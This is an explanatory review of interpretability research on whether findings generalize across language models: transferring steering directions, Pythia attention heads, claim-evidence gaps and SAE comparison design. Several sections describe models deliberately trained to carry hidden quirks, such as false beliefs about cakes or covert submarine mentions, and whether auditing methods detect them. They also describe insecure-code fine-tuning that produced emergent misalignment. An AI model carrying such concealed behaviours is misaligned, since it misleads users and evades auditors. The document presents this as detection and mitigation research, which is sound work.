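Coverage explains the results in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) less fully. Syed trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code, which made them insert code into answers to unrelated prompts. Each model's direction was its average activation after this training minus its average activation before it. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of responses containing code, out of 115, by 21 to 51.

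Syed then used ridge regression to map the directions between models. Six of the 12 pairs showed reductions of 13 to 46 responses, but in all six, a random direction of the same length did at least half as well. There was therefore little sign that these large effects depended on the mapped directions' orientation.

Low coverage could be part of the reason. Syed fitted the maps on what the paper calls "aligned activations", which probably means activations from before the insecure-code training. If so, the data may have varied very little along the direction this training created. Syed also used at most 115 prompts per map. Armstrong and colleagues cite the result as part of the mixed evidence on transfer, but don't claim that coverage explains it.

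Random directions reduced the count by no more than two responses when Syed matched their length to Llama's own direction, but by at least 23 when Syed matched it to the direction carried from Qwen to Llama. Coverage can't explain why the random directions worked in the second test. The target model and layer were the same in both tests, so the most likely difference is length. The carried direction may have been so long that a push of that size in any direction would have stopped Llama from writing code.

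A better test would add activations from the retrained models to the map's data and scale every direction to the length of the target's native one. If the carried directions then beat the random ones, gaps in the original data and overly long directions would explain the conflict. If they didn't, this kind of misalignment may differ between families in a way that refusal doesn't.

### Results that fall in between

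In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used maps fitted on neutral text to carry truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' above-chance performance, while carried steering directions had 44–93% of the native effect.

Steering directions seem to transfer less well than probes, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The native probes were nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect probe can lose much of its separation between the two classes while its score drops only slightly. When Sadeghi and Becker corrected for this, probes transferred better in nine of 12 cases, down from 11.

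Coverage might account for some of the steering loss, because the maps explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Sadeghi and Becker didn't refit the maps with those texts included, so we don't know how much of the loss that would remove. Their results are also a reason for caution about the larger study. Armstrong and colleagues steered only with the refusal direction, so their correctness and sentiment results don't show that those directions would steer equally well.

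Another comparison supports few conclusions because its native directions barely worked. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports Agarwal's study of 20 ordered pairs of five models. Steering succeeded in 71.0% of cases with carried directions and 68.0% with native ones, against a baseline of 65.7%. The difference between carried and native directions was not statistically significant. The recovery formula would give (71.0 − 65.7)/(68.0 − 65.7) = 230%, a meaningless figure that shows why Armstrong and colleagues excluded targets with weak native directions.

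### What a transferred direction leaves open

When the data used to fit the map includes harmful and harmless prompts, the regression learns where the target represents each kind. An accurate map will then turn the difference between the source's two averages into something close to the target's own difference. For refusal, transferring the direction is therefore close to building it in the target. A direction built in the target from only 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, so the transfer saved no labelling.

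The 54% from ordinary questions is in some ways stronger evidence that the models are alike, since that map's data contained no harmful instructions chosen for the purpose. The correctness results are also more informative, because the source supplied information that wasn't easy to find in the target without labels. When Armstrong and colleagues used the same 200 questions without labels, the best direction they could build in the target had a recovery of −14% on ARC, compared with 88% for the carried direction.

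Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the two models share a mechanism, but the results from Mistral 7B suggest a narrower reading. Mistral refused only 9% of harmful prompts and was hard to steer towards refusal. Directions taken from it still transferred to the other models, and every such run recovered at least 67%, as did all the others, when the map included all the task prompts. Mistral evidently distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, and the other models respond to that distinction by refusing.

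A carried direction can also steer a model without resembling the model's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions into Gemma from two source models, and their cosines with Gemma's own direction were −0.17 and −0.02. Both still had at least 70% of the native direction's steering effect, so two directions with similar effects may act on different parts of a model's activations.

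The rest of the feature space could differ even more. The map fitted on all nine domains explained less than half of the variance in the target model's activations. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise or nonlinear relationships, but some may come from features that the source model lacks. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that probes and steering directions carried over through a linear map, but SAEs needed additional training.

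To test whether the circuits match, researchers would have to transfer the intermediate steps of a computation between models, as well as its result. In the indirect object task, for example, they could record the output of one model's S-inhibition heads, map it into another model and check whether it redirects the attention of that model's name-mover heads. If it did, the two models would share a step in the computation, which successful steering alone can't show.

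## How far a result from one model or dataset can be extended

Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 models, so they could show how widely refusal directions transfer. Few studies test that many. In *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of research findings about AI models, most findings from the ICLR 2025 conference are based on one model and one dataset, although a few use as many as 19 models or 11 datasets. Anyone who wants to apply a single-model finding elsewhere needs a reason to expect it to hold there.

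### Five ways two mechanisms can correspond

Trott starts by asking what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism, and proposes five axes along which mechanisms can correspond:

| Axis | What the two mechanisms share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job they do | Both models have heads that continue repeated text |
| Position | Their layer or relative depth | The heads are about halfway through both models |
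| Development | When they appear in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | How they connect to other components | Each induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head |
| Configuration | Their geometry in weights or activations | The months lie in a circle in both models |

Two models must at least correspond in function to count as sharing a mechanism, and correspondence on other axes can strengthen the case. For example, Pythia and Mamba correspond in function when they continue repeated text, but Mamba has no attention heads that could correspond in position to Pythia's. A claim that two models share a mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the axis on which they correspond.

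*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also argues that requiring the same components in both models is too strict. Its method trains a sparse matrix to predict a faithful circuit in one model from the circuit in another. This tests whether the circuits have the same function without assuming that their components are in the same positions.

### What makes a finding likely to carry over

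Trott uses induction heads as the prime example of a finding that generalizes. One condition Trott draws from them is that the function should be closely tied to tokens and to the training objective. Text often contains repetition, so any model that predicts the next token benefits from tracking it, as induction heads do. There is less reason to expect a category that researchers bring to the model, such as politeness, to be universal.

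A simple operation can also build up to something more abstract. Some induction heads match similar items as well as exact repeats, which may help models learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers still dispute how much these heads contribute to that ability.

Both conditions come largely from one success, so they are still hypotheses. They also don't seem necessary. Attention sinks are common even though they depend little on which tokens appear in the text, so a shared design constraint can evidently make a pattern widespread too.

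How far a result extends may also depend on the layer it comes from. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar different models' representations are on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.875 before the layers where the models settle on an answer and 0.274 after them. The paper predicts that findings about how models process their input will transfer to other models, but that findings about reasoning in late layers mostly won't.

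The same paper warns about extending results across attention designs. In models where every head has its own keys, intervening on the most influential head changed 43–63% of answers, compared with 20% in models where heads share keys. Most circuit research has used the older design with separate keys, while many newer models use shared keys.

These are reasons to retest late-layer findings, but not to assume they will fail. Two models whose activations differ overall can still share the few directions that matter for a task, as the transfer of refusal directions suggests.

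### When and where heads form in 36 Pythia models

To test the axes, Trott chose an easy case, heads that attend to the previous token. The models were nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott ran ten English stories of about 1,000 words each through every model at 16 points in training and scored each head by

R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token. In a four-token sentence, a head that puts 90%, 60% and 30% of its attention on the previous token scores 0.6.

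The highest-scoring heads developed at nearly the same time in every model. Their scores began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. A curve with the training step as its only input explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper, and reached higher scores.

The position of these heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads showed only some tendency to appear in middle layers.

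Trott also correlated the models' curves over training. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, even if one ends up twice as high, so these correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. The Pythia models also share their training data and much of their training recipe, so the timing could reflect the recipe. Repeating the test on OLMo 2, which also has public checkpoints, would help determine whether it does.

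### From attention patterns to effects

Trott measured only where heads attend, which isn't enough to establish what they do, as Xu's results on name-mover heads in Pythia showed. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) added stress tests and ablations in a study of how Pythia distinguishes the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb".

One study measured how far apart a model's representations of a word were in 504 pairs of sentences, then tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the word's two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

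In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". When the clue to the noun's meaning was a verb instead, as in "swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to the verb. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clue in all these cases. A researcher who tested only the original sentences would have given the heads in both models the same label.

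Ablation also affected the two models differently. In Pythia-14M, removing the attention patterns of the chosen heads reduced the share of explained variation by about 3 percentage points more than removing those of control heads. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss averaged 0.1 points across layers, with none in the best-performing layer.

The heads in the larger model may be more redundant, as Rivière and Trott suggest. But the interventions also ablated different shares of each model's heads, two of 24 (8%) in Pythia-14M and six of 384 (less than 2%) in Pythia-410M. A fairer comparison would ablate the same share in both.

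Repeating the attention analysis on nine seeds of Pythia-14M again gave consistent timing, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the other half. Someone with a single seed could easily have reported the layer as a property of the model.

### Sixty-one models with planted quirks

Comparisons of interpretability methods can also fail to generalize. Researchers often test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an odd or unwanted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the results of such tests depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model.

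They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo 2 1B or Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods:

- Example chats that show the quirk, alone or mixed equally with unrelated data (two methods).
- Synthetic documents that express it indirectly, alone or mixed (two methods).
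- Preference training, in which the model learns to favour answers with the quirk over answers without it, alone or mixed (two methods).
- Integrated preference training, which repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added.

They then tried to detect the quirks with four techniques: activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens converts activations into the tokens they point towards, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers. In the main tests, each technique used the difference in activations between the trained model and the model it came from.

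#### Making the quirks equally strong

A model that mentions submarines in every military discussion is easier to detect than one that does so occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured the quirk rate, the share of answers to relevant prompts in which a language model judged the quirk to be present. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates for each quirk were similar.

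For the Italian food quirk in OLMo, integrated training used 378,301 examples and produced a quirk rate of 11.5%. Training on chats alone reached 11.3% with 1,632 examples and four times the learning rate. Training on documents alone reached 11.5% with 224 examples and ten times the learning rate. On test prompts, almost all models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version with the same quirk.

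They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared on unrelated prompts and that an investigator couldn't guess it from ordinary outputs. The submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the main results exclude them.

#### Results that changed with the quirk, the model and the layer

Some models were much easier to interpret than others, even when their quirk rates were similar. The ranking of training methods usually differed between quirks, and sometimes between base models. For example, the rankings for OLMo and Gemma were similar for the Italian food quirk but not for the cake quirk.

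The logit-lens scores for OLMo's submarine models show how unstable a ranking can be. Each score is the total probability the lens gives to relevant tokens among its top 100:

| Training method | Quirk rate | Score at second-to-last layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preferences | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Preferences, mixed | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Preferences, alone | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
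| Chats, mixed | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Chats, alone | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

The model trained on chats alone has the lowest score at one layer and the highest at the next. Two researchers who chose different layers would therefore disagree about which training method makes the quirk easiest to find.

A few results did carry over. Integrated training gave one of the two lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison. Quirks were also harder to find in models that learned them by imitating the ordinary outputs of another trained model. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these models, compared with 41% in models trained directly. Real unwanted behaviour probably arises in a way closer to integrated training, so benchmarks built on narrow fine-tuning may make interpretability look easier than it is.

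The differences don't seem to be due to chance. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models with two other data orders, the scores hardly changed. But most cake models already scored low, which left little room for variation.

Models with the same quirk rate can still behave differently. For example, two cake models could each state false facts in 30% of answers, with one repeating a single fact and the other using all eight. Training each quirk at several strengths, as the paper suggests, would show how much the rate itself matters.

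The SAE results on Gemma depended heavily on the prompts. On general prompts, only one of 12 models had more quirk-related latents than the noise threshold, and only barely. On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded it. An auditor who already suspected something about the military could therefore have used the SAE, but one with no idea where to look would probably have missed the quirk.

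### Claims stronger than their evidence

Part of the problem is how researchers describe single studies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They sorted both into three levels, illustrated here with refusal:

1. Association: the activations predict whether the model refuses.
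2. Intervention: changing the activations changes how often it refuses on the tested prompts.
3. Counterfactual: the model complied with a particular harmful request, but would have refused if its activations had been different.

A claim has a gap if its wording belongs to a higher level than its method. Ablation is at level 2, so describing its result as "the circuit" leaves a gap of one level, because ablation can show that a circuit contributes to the behaviour but not that it is the only circuit that could produce it. If a study trains a probe, which is at level 1, and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept, the gap is two levels.

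Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 they could score, 41.1% had a gap of one level and 12.4% had a gap of two, for a total of 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%).

The true rate is more uncertain than that interval suggests, because the interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling papers. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings with human oversight. When seven AI models rated the same claims from fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large), with Claude Opus 4.5 at 41.9%. For only 48% of claims did all seven models agree on whether there was a gap.

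Much of this disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. The rating instructions put "encodes" at level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, which a probe would be enough to support. They also rated "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". The study is good evidence that readers can easily take interpretability claims to mean more than the experiments showed. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it doesn't measure how many of the findings are wrong.

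The strength of a claim is separate from how far it extends. A flawless ablation in GPT-2 supports a causal claim about GPT-2 on the tested prompts, but adds little evidence about Llama. Authors following the checklist therefore also list which prompts, seeds and ablation methods they varied, and state where the claim stops applying.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar checklist for claims about small circuits, along with a tool that uses a language model to search a written explanation for the required evidence. The seven raters' disagreement is a reason to check such a tool's results against human judgments.

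### A comparison that separates the model from the text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model A, from one family, represents more clinical concepts than model B, from another. Comparing public SAEs would mix up the models with the SAEs' training text and settings. A sounder comparison would have five parts:

1. Train SAEs on both models with web text and, separately, with medical text. Use the same documents for both models, the same dictionary size and sparsity, and layers at the same relative depth.
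2. Train three SAEs with different seeds for each combination of model and text, because two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ so much.
3. Test every SAE on the same new mixture of web and medical text. Measure how often latents are active per word, since the tokenizers differ, and have someone label them without knowing which model they came from.
4. Repeat everything on copies of both models with random weights.
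5. Ablate the clinical latents and check whether the model gets worse at answering medical questions.

The result might look like this, using invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of an SAE's live latents that represent clinical concepts.

| | Model A, web | Model A, medical | Model B, web | Model B, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three seeds | 3, 4, 5 | 23, 24, 25 | 5, 6, 7 | 25, 26, 27 |
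| Average | 4 | 24 | 6 | 26 |
| Average for random copies | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Difference | 1 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

The effect of the model is the average difference between B and A on the same text, and the effect of the text is the average difference between medical and web text in the same model:

model effect = [(6 − 4) + (26 − 24)] / 2 = 2 points

text effect = [(24 − 4) + (26 − 6)] / 2 = 20 points

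Comparing a web SAE for model A with a medical SAE for model B would show a difference of 26 − 4 = 22 points, almost all of it due to the different text domains.

The remaining 2-point difference between models is probably real, though small. Results from different seeds within each combination have a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives the model effect a standard error of about 0.6. With only one SAE per combination, the researcher could not have determined whether the difference was more than noise.

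The grid can also show that the effect of the model depends on the text. If model B's medical average were 36 instead of 26, it would lead by 2 points on web text and by 12 on medical text. The average lead of 7 points would describe neither case, so the researcher should report the two results separately.

Part of the text effect needs no learning by the model, because it also appears in the random copies. In those copies, medical text raises the share from 3% to 15%, which accounts for 12 of the 20 points, perhaps because the SAEs learn latents for individual medical words. Subtracting the random copies' shares is only a rough correction, but it reduces the text effect to 8 points, while the model effect stays at 2.

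Now suppose that ablating the clinical latents from the medical SAEs lowers accuracy on medical questions by 12 points in model A and 4 points in model B. Ablating equal numbers of equally active random latents lowers it by 2 points in both, and accuracy on other questions hardly changes. Model B would then have more clinical latents but depend on them less, at least for these questions, so counting latents alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

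Testing circuits with one kind of intervention may not be enough, because it can miss large differences between models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, produced 12 circuits in several model families. Under patching, every circuit scored at least 0.91 and beat a random circuit of the same size. But when other components were ablated to test whether the circuit was sufficient, scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the indirect object task.

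This design still compares only two models. The three seeds vary only the SAE training, since developers rarely release several training runs of the same model. To compare families, the researcher would need several models from each. If the shares on web text were 2%, 4% and 9% in one family and 3%, 6% and 9% in the other, the averages would differ by only 1 point, while models within a family would differ by up to 7. Knowing a model's family would then help very little in predicting how many clinical latents to expect.

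### What a study of one model can establish

This grid requires 24 SAEs for a single layer of each model, and it answers only one narrow question. With the same effort, a researcher could learn much more about one model, and those findings can guide later comparisons. The comparison of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE depended on the earlier study of GPT-2 small, which identified the types of heads to look for.

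A result from one model can also be enough to show that something is possible, or that a supposed rule has exceptions. For example, Mamba can continue repeated text without attention heads, so a language model doesn't need them for that task. But such a result can't show how common the behavior or exception is in other models.

Other studies only need to describe one model, as when a company checks a model before release. Trott quotes an earlier argument that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of great importance to society and hope that they stopped changing every year. These models do keep changing, so researchers studying a single model still have to check whether their results hold for the next version.

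Automation may make studies easier to repeat on other models. In *CircuitKIT*, switching models required changing only the model's name. Older studies can be harder to repeat. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) set out to rerun a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extend it to Llama 3.1 8B, but many of the original scripts needed major changes before they worked.

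Trott argues that a theory of generalization would be useful even if researchers could automatically analyse every new model. They would still need to say which of the many circuits they had collected were alike, and in what respect. A good theory would also predict, before any analysis, which pairs of models would share a mechanism.
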